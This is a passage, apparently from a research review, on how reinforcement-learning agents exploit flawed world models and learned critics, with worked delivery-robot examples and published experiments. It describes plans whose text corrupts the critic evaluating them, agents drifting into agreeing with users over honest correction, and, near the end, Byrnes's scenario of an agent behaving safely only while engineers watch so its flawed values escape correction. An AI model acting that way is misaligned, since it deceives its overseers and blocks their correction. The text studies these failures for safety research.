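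Turner's distinction matters for one kind of failure. If the delivery robot wants parcels to arrive safely, a plan that hides the risk of a weak floor is bad by the robot's own standard, so the robot has a reason to avoid looking for such plans. That reason doesn't help the owner if the robot has learned to want something slightly different from what its owner wants, as in Shah's quartz example. Even when the robot wants to avoid overrated plans, a wide enough search will select them by accident.

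### Plans that corrupt their evaluator

A plan may also change the evaluator while the evaluator is considering it. Turner imagines a group of people who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. At least one possible plan would probably impair their thinking as they considered it, making them stop early and report a huge number. A plan to build a persuasive superintelligence could have a similar effect if the evaluator simulated the plan in enough detail to be persuaded by the superintelligence.

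A plan that changes the critic evaluating it is a case between model exploitation and model tampering. A neural network with fixed weights can give a plan the wrong score, but reading the plan doesn't change the network, so this is ordinary exploitation. A person, however, can remember a misleading argument and judge later plans differently. The same can happen to a program that keeps notes as it reads or treats part of a plan as instructions to run. If the agent's own critic changes in this way, the effect is the same as tampering, even though the agent never decided to edit it.

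Suppose the robot's critic reads plans as text and keeps notes. One description of route B, which crosses the weak floor, contains a passage that leads the critic to record the penalty for a collapse as 5 instead of 90. Route B then scores 7 instead of -10, just as it would after a direct edit to the critic, and beats the safe route. If the robot had considered this change as a separate action, its original critic would have scored it at -10 and rejected it. But current-model evaluation works only if the original critic finishes scoring a change before the change takes effect. Here, the passage changes the critic while the critic is still scoring the route.

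The robot could use a fresh copy of the critic for every plan. This would stop the false note from affecting later plans, but route B would still get its score of 7. The robot would do better to show a fresh critic only the predicted outcomes, such as a 20 per cent chance of collapse, and not the text of the plan. The critic would then score B at -10, as long as the summary of outcomes did not include the misleading passage.

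Current-model evaluation can still protect the robot earlier, when it decides whether to read a plan at all. Suppose reading some unfamiliar plans would let the robot find one worth 7, but with probability c a plan would corrupt the critic and send the robot over the weak floor. The stakes are the same as for the edit that might have damaged the robot's collapse estimate, so the robot should read the plans only if c is below about 6 per cent. It has to estimate c from the plans' source or type, because reading them would expose it to the corruption. A planner that scores every possible plan never makes this decision. This protection may also fail if an agent wants high ratings for their own sake, because its present critic may count the corrupted rating as a success, much as a reward-maximising agent counts the false rewards from a delusion box.

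One commenter told Turner that a careful evaluator with 5,000 years could use the first 4,999 to improve itself, then return an error if it still didn't feel safe looking at the plan. Turner replied that some plan would get through unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. Turner's objection is weaker when an agent chooses from a short list of simple actions, because few of them could contain an attack on the evaluator. Turner expects the problem to return if each action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English.

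An evaluator could avoid interpreting plans by comparing each one with a text its designers have already approved, and giving 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. No argument in a plan could affect such a check. But the designers would have to write the approved plan themselves, so they could not use the agent to find plans they hadn't thought of.

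## Model and critic exploitation in reinforcement learning experiments

Researchers can look for model exploitation by training an agent inside a learned world model and then running it in the real environment. If the agent scores far higher in the model, the model's errors account for part of that score. The agent may have found those errors, or the model may overestimate scores for all behavior, and only some experiments can distinguish these cases.

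### An agent trained inside its own version of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

They first recorded 10,000 games played at random. They used these games to train one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second, the world model, to predict the next compressed picture and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside the world model, using an evolutionary algorithm that favoured the controllers that survived longest.

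In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form anyway, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, but neither trick works in the real game.

The world model predicts a range of possible next pictures, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the program picks among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

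| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random moves score about 210 in the real game, so the controllers with near-perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful for playing it. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. Extra randomness makes it harder for a controller to rely on a trick that works only if the model responds in one particular way. Too much randomness makes the model too hard to learn from, and the real score fell when the temperature was raised to 1.30.

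The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the result at 0.10, because the controller had to move in a particular way to produce them. At 0.10 the imagined monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so the controller could get a near-perfect score without finding any flaw.

The controller could also read the world model's hidden state, the numbers the network uses to keep track of the imagined game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and note that the controller can look for ways to manipulate the hidden state. But it could do so only through its moves in the game. The network's learned weights stayed fixed, so this was model exploitation rather than model tampering.

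### Why critics overestimate

A learned critic can mislead an agent even when the agent has no world model. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate of an action's value toward

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose ten actions are available, each really worth 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the largest of the ten averages about 0.15. This is the optimizer's curse built into a learning rule.

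The error then feeds on itself, because the inflated target becomes the estimate that earlier updates use. If taking the maximum adds an error b at every step, the total overestimate B satisfies B = γ(B + b), which gives

B = γb / (1 - γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is 9b, so errors of about 0.1 have grown into an overestimate of about 1.4.

Taking the maximum causes this bias, and noise alone does not. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward noise averaging zero doesn't change the average update of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The result doesn't apply to a reward model that overrates the same action every time, because that error doesn't average out.

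Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, that learn from different experience. To update Q₁, the algorithm:

1. finds the action that Q₁ rates highest in the next situation;
2. looks up the value that Q₂ gives to that action;
3. uses the value from Q₂ in the target.

When Q₁ overrates an action by chance, Q₂ is no more likely than usual to overrate it. TD3, a 2018 algorithm, uses a more cautious estimate, the lower of two critics' values. The next table applies each rule to the ten worthless actions, first with independent errors and then with errors correlated at 0.5. In the last row, the first critic chooses the action.

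| Value used in the target | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlated errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum of one critic | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second critic's value for the first critic's choice | 0 | 0.08 |
| Lower of the two critics' values for that choice | -0.005 | 0.07 |

Both remedies leave about half of the bias in place when the critics' errors are correlated. Two critics trained on similar data may well share errors, and if neither accounts for the weak floor in the delivery robot's building, taking the lower value doesn't correct the mistake. The remedies can also underestimate values. When some actions are better than others, Q₁ will sometimes choose the wrong one, and the value from Q₂ will then be lower than the best action's true value.

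An agent that acts in the world can correct some of its overestimates by trying the actions it overrates and observing the results. If it learns only from a fixed set of logs, it can't correct its estimates or its world model this way.

### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

Most remedies for world-model errors either make the agent distrust unfamiliar predictions or make it rely on fewer of them.

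**Ensembles.** Engineers train several world models on the same data, each from a different random start. The models' predictions are usually similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. In the earlier example, the robot's only world model estimated the risk of collapse on the untested path by the wall at 0.01. That gave the path a score of 9, although the true risk was 0.3. Suppose five models instead estimated the risk at 0.01, 0.09, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average is 0.2, which gives the path a score of -10, so the robot takes the safe route. But if the logs contain only trips over sound floors, all five estimates might be near 0.01. The path would then score 9 again, and the agreement would make the prediction look more reliable than it is.

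**Short rollouts.** A rollout is a sequence of predictions in which each prediction starts from the last. Errors build up with each step, so some methods start each rollout from a real, recorded situation and stop after a few steps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated balancing task, and credits this partly to its short horizon and to replanning at every step. With a short rollout, the critic has to evaluate everything after the last step. If the robot predicts ten steps ahead and the weak floor is thirty steps away, the rollout ends before the collapse.

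**Penalties for uncertainty.** The agent can also lose reward for entering situations where its model may be wrong:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) - λu(s, a)

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty λu from the reward the model predicts, where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ is the penalty's weight. It proves that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's total penalised reward in the model cannot exceed its true return. The agent can therefore raise the minimum return it is guaranteed without testing a plan in the real world.

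For the path by the wall, the model's error is 0.3 - 0.01 = 0.29. A collapse scores 100 points less than a safe crossing, so λ = 100, and the path scores 9 - 29 = -20, its true value. If the estimate of the error is only 0.01, the path scores 8 and the robot takes it. If the estimate is too high, the robot can lose a good route, since a penalty of 29 on an untested path that was actually safe would make the robot avoid it.

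The true error is unknown in practice, so MOPO trains an ensemble in which each member predicts an outcome and a standard deviation, and it uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, describes the usual penalty in such methods as disagreement between ensemble members, which is a different quantity. Even when every member predicts a small standard deviation, their predicted outcomes can differ or share the same error.

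### What the penalty gained and where it failed

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, an earlier method that uses an ensemble and starts its predicted rollouts from recorded situations, but applies no penalty. Both learned from fixed logs of simulated robots. In two tests, the logs came from robots doing one task, and the agent had to learn a different one. The scores below are average returns.

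| New task | Best episode in the logs | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO (penalty) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-legged runner has to jump | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Four-legged walker has to run at an angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

The ensemble and rollouts were enough to outperform the logged data in the first task but were almost useless in the second. Across twelve standard datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO 23.5, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO did better on eleven of the twelve.

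The exception was a one-legged hopping robot whose logs mixed expert and mediocre performances. MOPO scored 24 there and MBPO scored 56, while imitating the logs scored 112. On the logs of a half-trained two-legged walker, MOPO scored 18 and a method without a world model scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that logs with little variety make it hard to learn a model that generalizes beyond them.

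Robotics researchers still use the same idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots, and *HaWMPO* (2026) adjusts the reward for each predicted video clip using a separate network's estimate of how much of the clip is hallucinated. That network is a learned critic, so a policy might learn to produce errors that the network fails to detect.

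### How far ahead a flawed model is safe

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyzes mathematically what these remedies can achieve. It calls a world model exploitable if the model reverses the true ranking of any two policies. The paper proves that when the agent can choose any small variation on some policy, a model whose ranking differs at all from the true one must reverse at least one pair. The model's errors can't all be the harmless kind, in which it ranks two policies as equal when one is better. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

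The theorem does not show that an agent will find such a pair, or that the mistake would matter if it did. A second result therefore counts only reversals in which the model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are no such reversals as long as the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 - γ), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 - ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where δ is the largest error in any probability the model assigns, over all situations and actions. With ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 is safe for a horizon of 11 steps, and multiplying the horizon by about ten, to 101 steps, requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate.

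Because δ is the largest error anywhere, a large error in one place can shorten the safe horizon. The robot's error of 0.29 by the wall would reduce it to 2.9 steps, even if the model were perfect everywhere else.

### Robots that exploit their world models

In the clearest recent case, a humanoid robot has to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a large video world model on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot and trained policies inside the model. One policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the imagined box then teleported into its grasp. Another kept the hand at a distance while the box slid toward it on its own.

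Amigo and colleagues used such policies to find and repair the model's weak spots:

1. They trained a policy to get as much reward as possible inside the model.
2. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, where the trick failed, and recorded what happened.
3. They added the recordings to the data and trained the world model further.

Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data, and the updated model no longer showed these errors. A policy trained in it lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. The repairs don't fully explain this success, because a different learning algorithm, PPO, succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts after training in the same world model. Imitating human demonstrations, without a world model, succeeded in 7 of 10.

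The project also shows how an uncertainty penalty could fail. Amigo and colleagues used a smaller, faster model as well as the large one. When they drew several predictions from it, these differed from one another by only 0.275 times as much as they differed from reality, compared with 0.665 for the large model. They call the small model "confidently wrong". A penalty based on the spread of its predictions would have been too small by a factor of nearly four. Policies trained entirely in the small model failed every real-world trial in all three tasks tested.

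*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one example, the world model predicts a successful grasp but the real grasp fails. Training on such predictions rewards the policy for the failed grasp. In the paper's own world model, a standard measure of visual error rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512 frames.

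To limit this, they start many rollouts shortly before the difficult moment in a task, often from situations where the current policy has failed. They also update the world model once with data from the improved policy, since that policy will reach situations that were not in the old model's training data. The table compares the results with those of WMPO, which uses its world model as an ordinary simulator.

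| Test | Before training | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated tasks, average | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Longest simulated tasks | 13.8% | 13.8% | 35.8% |
| Real Franka robot arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Real Piper robot arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO gained nothing on the longest tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of shorter rollouts.

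Other evidence supports updating the model as the policy changes. *Rollback* (2026) compares a fixed world model with one that learns from new attempts. Between the first and last quarters of a rollout, the fixed model's error rose from 12.5 to 23.7, while the updated model's rose from 10.5 to 14.5. When the updated model replayed eight failed attempts five times each, the reward model classified none of the forty replays as successful. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that two rounds of improving the policy and world model together raised real-world success by 36.7 per cent on one task and 26.6 per cent on another.

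### Models that predict success too often

A world model can overrate plans even when no agent is searching for its errors. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions for a video model specified that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a convincing video of the robot lifting it. The paper attributes this to training data that contained mostly successful attempts. This bias toward success makes exploitation easier, because an agent doesn't have to do anything unusual for the model to predict that a bad grasp will succeed.

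*GroundedDream* (2026) measured the effect by running several versions of a robot policy in world models and in a physics simulator. Two of the world models consistently overestimated success, by the largest margin for the weakest policies. A developer who relied on those models would therefore underestimate the difference between good and bad policies.

A planner can suffer from both problems at once. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) tested a latent planner, which predicts compressed descriptions of the future instead of pictures, on a task with a cube. The planner failed on 23 of 30 problems, and its world model had predicted success in 21 of those failures. In a second test, over 48 runs of the video game Pong, the world model never predicted a lower return than the policy got. If errors had been equally likely in both directions, about half of the predictions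 should have been too low. These results don't distinguish a model that is optimistic about every plan from a planner that picks out the overrated ones. Distinguishing them would require the same measurement on plans chosen at random.

The Pong test also showed that a natural safeguard, checking each prediction against the next real frame, can miss errors. In one game, the imagined game drifted away from the real one over many steps, and the model gave the player a point that was never scored. A check that restarted from the real game at each step did not detect the false point.

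Making a model more pessimistic can also make it worse at telling good actions from bad ones. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found this when it trained a model to treat every altered replay as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The average gap between the values the model gave to successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for a repair that used the true outcomes. Even the repair that used true outcomes had no statistically established benefit when the robot used the model to choose the best of several plans.

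Learned critics of robot behaviour have similar blind spots. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training a robot against a critic that judges video could increase both its success rate and how often it handled the wrong object. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. On a drawer task, one such critic classified a larger share of the wrong-object attempts as successful than it did of the real successes.

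### Exploited errors, but no known edits

None of these agents is known to have decided to edit its world model or critic. The Doom controller and the humanoid's policies exploited errors that training had left in their models. In the humanoid project, people changed the model to remove the errors.

These experiments are only weak evidence that agents would refuse to tamper. The Doom controller could only move the player, and the humanoid's policy could only move the robot, so neither had an action that rewrote a model's weights. To test current-model evaluation, an experiment would need to include such an action and an agent that can predict its effects.

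The experiments also don't show whether a capable planner would look for its critic's mistakes. An evolutionary algorithm found the Doom tricks by keeping the controllers that scored well, and a controller with 1,088 parameters was too simple to understand that it was exploiting errors. Alex Turner accepts that unrestrained optimisation finds errors, as these results show, but his argument concerns an agent that understands the optimizer's curse and narrows its own search to avoid it.

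Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, claims that agents with world models are more capable of reward hacking and of feigning good behaviour because they can simulate the consequences of their actions. Parmar's experiments instead test whether an attacker can mislead a world model by altering a single observation. The main test used a small, untrained network with random weights. One step after the attack, its error was 2.26 times that of a comparison network without memory, but by the fifth step the ratio had fallen to 0.021. Over 30 steps, the attack changed a total reward of about -0.51 by less than 0.001.

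In a second network, which adds randomness to its predictions, the ratio after one step was 0.65, and in a test version of DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, it was about 0.03. Parmar warns against applying the first result to full-sized systems. The paper also describes a hypothetical robot that finds a motion its reward model overrates and repeats it without finishing the task, but this would be model exploitation rather than tampering. Parmar acknowledges that no one has directly demonstrated the paper's claims about deceptive agents in frontier world models.

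## How learning can bend a model toward flattering predictions

The Doom controller could exploit errors in its world model but could not add new ones. Other training methods keep adjusting the world model while the agent learns, sometimes in whatever direction raises the predicted reward. These changes bypass current-model evaluation.

### Training a model to predict more reward

Most world models learn by predicting recorded data. Suppose the delivery robot's logs show a collapse on one crossing in five. A standard training loss for its collapse estimate p is

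loss(p) = -0.2 ln p - 0.8 ln(1 - p)

which is lowest at p = 0.2. Now suppose training also favours changes that raise the score of the short route B, which is 10 - 100p, and gives this second aim a weight λ:

loss(p) = -0.2 ln p - 0.8 ln(1 - p) - λ(10 - 100p)

With λ = 0.1, the lowest point of the loss moves to p ≈ 0.018. B then scores about 8.2, and the robot crosses the weak floor. Any λ above about 0.042 pushes the estimate below 0.04, where B scores higher than the safe route S. More data of the same kind would not weaken the pull toward a higher score, because the loss is an average over crossings.

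Learning from reward has this effect only when training pushes the predicted reward up, whether or not the robot gets that reward. If training instead teaches the world model to predict rewards accurately, a model that predicted 10 for a trip that earned -90 would lower its prediction.

### Where Dreamer blocks the change

Dreamer is a series of agents that practise inside a learned world model. They learn from gradients, which show how to change a network's weights to improve some score. In the first version, described in *Dream to Control* (2019), the actor, which chooses actions, is trained with gradients that show how a different action would change the imagined future and its predicted value. These gradients pass through the world model, so they could also show how to change the model to make the predicted value higher. Dreamer avoids this by holding the world model fixed while the agent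 learns to act. The second version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), does the same, so gradients from the actor and the critic, which predicts value, do not affect the model's representations.

Reward has some influence on DreamerV3's world model, which learns both to predict rewards and to reconstruct what the agent sees. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested how much each kind of learning matters by stopping either the reward and value predictions or the reconstructions from shaping the model's representations on 14 tasks. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that has to reconstruct images must keep some details that don't affect reward.

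*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent whose world model, policy and reward predictor share one large network. Two safeguards keep their roles separate. First, the policy and reward predictor can read the world model's internal state, but the world model has no access to the agent's task. If it did, it might learn from recordings of skilled players that someone looking for diamonds usually finds them, and then predict diamonds whatever the agent did. Second, the main network stays frozen while the agent practises.

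Unfreezing the network brought small additional benefits but took more compute. If the network is unfrozen, training has to keep applying the original prediction losses so that the world model and reward predictor keep working. Those losses serve the same purpose as the recorded collapses in the robot example, and how well they protect the model depends on how strongly the other training works against them.

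*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares Dreamer 4's training to that of large language models, with the difference that a language model is both the policy and the world model. Training a language model to make better choices can therefore also change its predictions, unless developers prevent this.

### What a MuZero model can leave out

MuZero, an agent that plays board games and Atari games, learns a world model only for planning. The model predicts rewards, values and good moves. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), its hidden state does not have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

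Suppose the delivery robot had a model like this and received a reward of 10 for every delivery, while its owner paid for any collapse. If a collapse changed none of the robot's later rewards or choices, the model could represent a sound floor and a collapsed one in the same way. Its reward predictions would be accurate, but it would contain no estimate of collapse, optimistic or otherwise.

Training on real rewards also makes the model accurate mainly for the kinds of behaviour that produced them. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained dozens of MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play Breakout. They then compared the values each agent's model predicted for various policies with their actual values. The error grew as the policies became less like the one that gathered the data, which limits how much an agent can improve by planning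 with the model.

MuZero's search partly makes up for this. A separate network suggests promising moves, and the search spends more time on them. The model tends to be more accurate for these moves. Jinke He and colleagues point out that this indirectly takes the model's uncertainty into account, somewhat like the penalties in MOPO.

### Planning backward from success

The clearest case of a flattering model comes from planning as inference. In this method, the agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions it probably took, instead of asking which action has the best expected result. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the mathematics and where the method goes wrong.

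The method treats success as an event that is more likely when rewards are high, in proportion to exp(reward/α). The temperature α controls how strongly the agent favours high rewards. By Bayes' rule, assuming success changes the probability of each next state s′ to

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′)/α) / Z

where V(s′) is the value of what follows and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a correct answer to the wrong question. Someone who has won the lottery must have bought a ticket, and the winning numbers must have come up, but only the first of these was under the winner's control.

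For the robot on route B, let α = 10. Assuming success multiplies the 0.8 chance that the floor holds by e¹, or 2.718, and the 0.2 chance of collapse by e⁻⁹, or 0.00012. After rescaling, the probability of collapse is about 0.00001. The method scores B by its soft value,

10 × ln(0.8 × e¹ + 0.2 × e⁻⁹) ≈ 7.8

which is higher than the 6 for the safe route, although B's true expected value is -10.

Making a collapse worse hardly changes this result. If it were worth -9,000 instead of -90, B would still score 7.8, because the collapse already contributes almost nothing to the sum. At this temperature, B would beat S at any collapse risk below about 33 per cent, compared with 4 per cent using ordinary expected values.

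According to Levine, the method is optimistic because it wrongly treats the agent as if it could choose the outcomes of chance events as well as its own actions. The method applies a penalty that grows as the agent's chosen probabilities move away from the real ones. For the robot, planning as if the floor will hold incurs a penalty of about 2.2 points but raises the expected result on B from -10 to nearly 10. The problem disappears when each action has only one possible outcome.

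The standard repair is to hold the dynamics fixed, so that assuming success can change the agent's actions but not its predictions of what they lead to. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

and B goes back to -10. The agent still chooses actions with some randomness, in proportion to exp(Q/α). The table shows how often the robot would take B when S is its only alternative.

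| Temperature α | Collapse estimate after assuming success | Soft value of B | Takes B, without the repair | Takes B, with the repair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | practically 0 | 9.8 | 98% | practically 0% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 7.8 | 54% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.08 | -3.5 | 48% | 46% |

Lowering the temperature makes the robot choose more carefully with the repair but more recklessly without it, because a low temperature then favours the best possible outcome of each action.

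The repair stops the robot's goals from biasing its estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong. Levine fixes the predictions at the true dynamics, which a learning agent does not know. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises how Levine frames the control of an unknown system and presents K-learning as a modification of that framing.

### An optimistic model with a correction

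An optimistic world model can be useful if the agent's reward corrects for the optimism. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains such a model on purpose. It trains the model and the policy toward the same goal of producing sequences of events that look realistic and earn high rewards.

The best model for this purpose multiplies the real probability of each sequence by the reward the sequence earns, then rescales. A simplified one-step example shows why this need not mislead the agent. The method requires positive rewards, so suppose a safe crossing earns a reward of 10 and a collapse earns 1. With a 0.2 chance of collapse, the true average reward is 8.2. The optimistic model lowers the chance of collapse to 0.2 / 8.2, or about 0.024, which raises its average reward to 9.8.

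To correct this overestimate, the policy learns from a modified reward. Leaving out discounting, it is

ln(reward) + ln(p / q)

where p is the real probability of what happened and q is the model's. A safe crossing gets 2.30 - 0.20 = 2.10. A collapse gets 0 + 2.10 = 2.10. Both equal the logarithm of 8.2, the true average. With any other model, the average modified reward would be lower, so the calculation never makes the policy look better than it is. Eysenbach and colleagues prove this for any model and any policy over many steps: the modified total cannot exceed the logarithm of the true expected return.

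One test used a 10-by-10 grid where random noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares. In the learned model, the noise pushed the agent toward the goal. The agent still learned to reach the goal in the real grid faster than Q-learning with a perfectly accurate model did. In a second grid, the model was too coarse to represent obstacles properly, but the modified reward steered the agent away from the places where the model was wrong. Without the modified reward, the agent tried to walk through a wall.

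An earlier method, VMBPO, also trains the model and policy toward one goal but does not take the logarithm of the reward. It calculates an upper bound on performance, so a policy can look better than it is. In a test with three states, one state gave slightly more reward than its alternative, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and received less reward than the method with the logarithm, which chose the alternative.

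The guarantee is weaker in practice. An agent does not know the real probability p, so it must estimate the correction with a classifier, a network that learns to tell real events from events the model generated. The bound holds only if the classifier is as good as possible. On harder robot tasks, the correction also discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and kept the optimistic model. That combination has no lower bound, and their theory implies it can overestimate returns.

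In one of these tasks, the model imagined a puck sliding toward the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. The humanoid robot's world model had made a similar mistake with a box, but its training did not favour such predictions. The version without the correction still performed about as well as MBPO on three movement tasks, and better on four tasks with a robotic hand. On a task with a drawer, its value estimates were also more accurate than MBPO's. An optimistic model therefore does not always produce a bad policy, at least when the agent keeps collecting real experience, as it did here.

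### Beliefs that an agent's own data cannot correct

A learning agent also affects its model by choosing what to experience. A robot that underestimates the danger of the floor will cross it and see collapses, but one that overestimates the danger will stay on S and never learn that it was wrong. Ordinary trial and error therefore corrects optimistic mistakes more reliably than pessimistic ones, as long as the model can represent what the agent sees.

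In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can use only a limited family of models, which may not include the true one. The agent repeatedly fits the best model it can to the data its own actions have produced, then chooses the best action according to that model. Using a method from economics, they work out which behaviours can continue indefinitely in this loop.

One example is an AI system that either agrees with a user or gives an honest correction. People approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The agent's models have only one adjustable number, θ, and all assume that people approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 - θ. The agent therefore cannot represent a world where people usually approve of both.

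Suppose people approve of honesty 80 per cent of the time and of agreement 60 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees will learn θ = 0.6. It concludes that honesty would succeed only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns θ = 0.2 and stays honest. An agent that starts out agreeing more than 75 per cent of the time will settle on always agreeing, even though honesty would earn more approval.

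Xu and colleagues prove that if people approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, only honesty can last. If both rates are above one half, either behaviour can become permanent. If both are below one half, the agent switches back and forth, because each behaviour produces data that makes the other look better. An agent with an accurate model would be honest whenever people approved of honesty more often than agreement.

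Their model of deception fits the delivery robot closely. A deceptive act pays well if it succeeds and badly if someone detects it, while honesty has a fixed, moderate payoff. The agent can believe only that the risk of detection lies within a certain range. The deciding number is

critical risk = (success - safe payoff) / (success - failure)

For the robot, this is (10 - 6) / (10 + 90) = 0.04, the threshold at which it switches routes. With a true collapse risk of 0.2, its behaviour depends on the beliefs available to it:

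- If its estimate can only be between 0 and 0.03, every collapse pushes the estimate toward 0.03 and no further. B still scores 7, so the robot keeps crossing.
- If the range is 0.01 to 0.5, a robot that crosses will learn the true risk and switch to S. It then gets no new data about the floor, so a low estimate could return and tempt it to try B again.
- If the range is 0.05 to 0.5, the robot always takes S.

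In the first case, raising the true risk to 0.9 would change nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore propose designing the range of beliefs an agent can hold, which they consider more important than adjusting rewards or penalties. But their formula gives penalties a larger role. If the robot's critic valued a collapse at -190, the critical risk would fall to 0.02, and an estimate of 0.03 would be enough to keep the robot off the floor. Restricting the range also has a drawback, because a robot that cannot believe the risk is below 0.05 will keep avoiding the floor after builders have made it safe.

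They also ran behavioural experiments on six families of language models, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and report that the results matched the predicted regions of safe and unsafe behaviour. It is harder to establish that the models behaved this way for the reason the theory gives. A large language model can at least describe a person who values both honesty and agreement, so the one-number family is probably too simple to describe what such a model can represent.

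### Choosing which lessons to learn

An agent that understands how it learns can also choose its experiences for their effect on its future values. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Steven Byrnes points out that people do this all the time. Someone who puts their phone across the room to avoid checking Facebook is changing their future rewards to stay productive. Some people give themselves electric shocks with a wristband to break a habit.

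Byrnes expects an advanced planning agent to have similar reasons to protect parts of its present value function. Suppose the robot's critic wrongly values a collapse at -5, so B scores 7. On weekdays, engineers watch the robot and correct its critic after any collapse. The robot predicts that a corrected critic would always choose S, which is worth 1 less per trip by its present values. It can avoid this by taking S on weekdays and B at weekends. The training data then contain no collapses, so the critic stays uncorrected even though the robot never edits it or blocks the engineers.

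The planner does use current-model evaluation here. It cannot veto individual learning updates, but it can predict how an experience will change its critic and avoid that experience. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes expects the agent to go further and sabotage the process that edits its desires, unless it comes to want the edits to continue. This argument assumes that the agent keeps learning after release, so it is weaker for systems that do nearly all their learning beforehand.

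The value function can also go wrong without any manipulation, because the learning algorithm has to infer what caused a reward. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had fallen in love, when she was coming down with flu. Some mistakes fit all the evidence, as when an agent is punished whenever someone catches it lying, which is consistent with both "lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad".

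Wanting reward for its own sake also always fits the evidence, since reward was present every time the agent was rewarded. But Byrnes thinks an agent is more likely to develop a weak desire for reward that competes with its other desires than to want only reward. When an unexpected reward arrives, the agent is usually thinking about food, friends or a finished task as well as the reward, so those gain value too.

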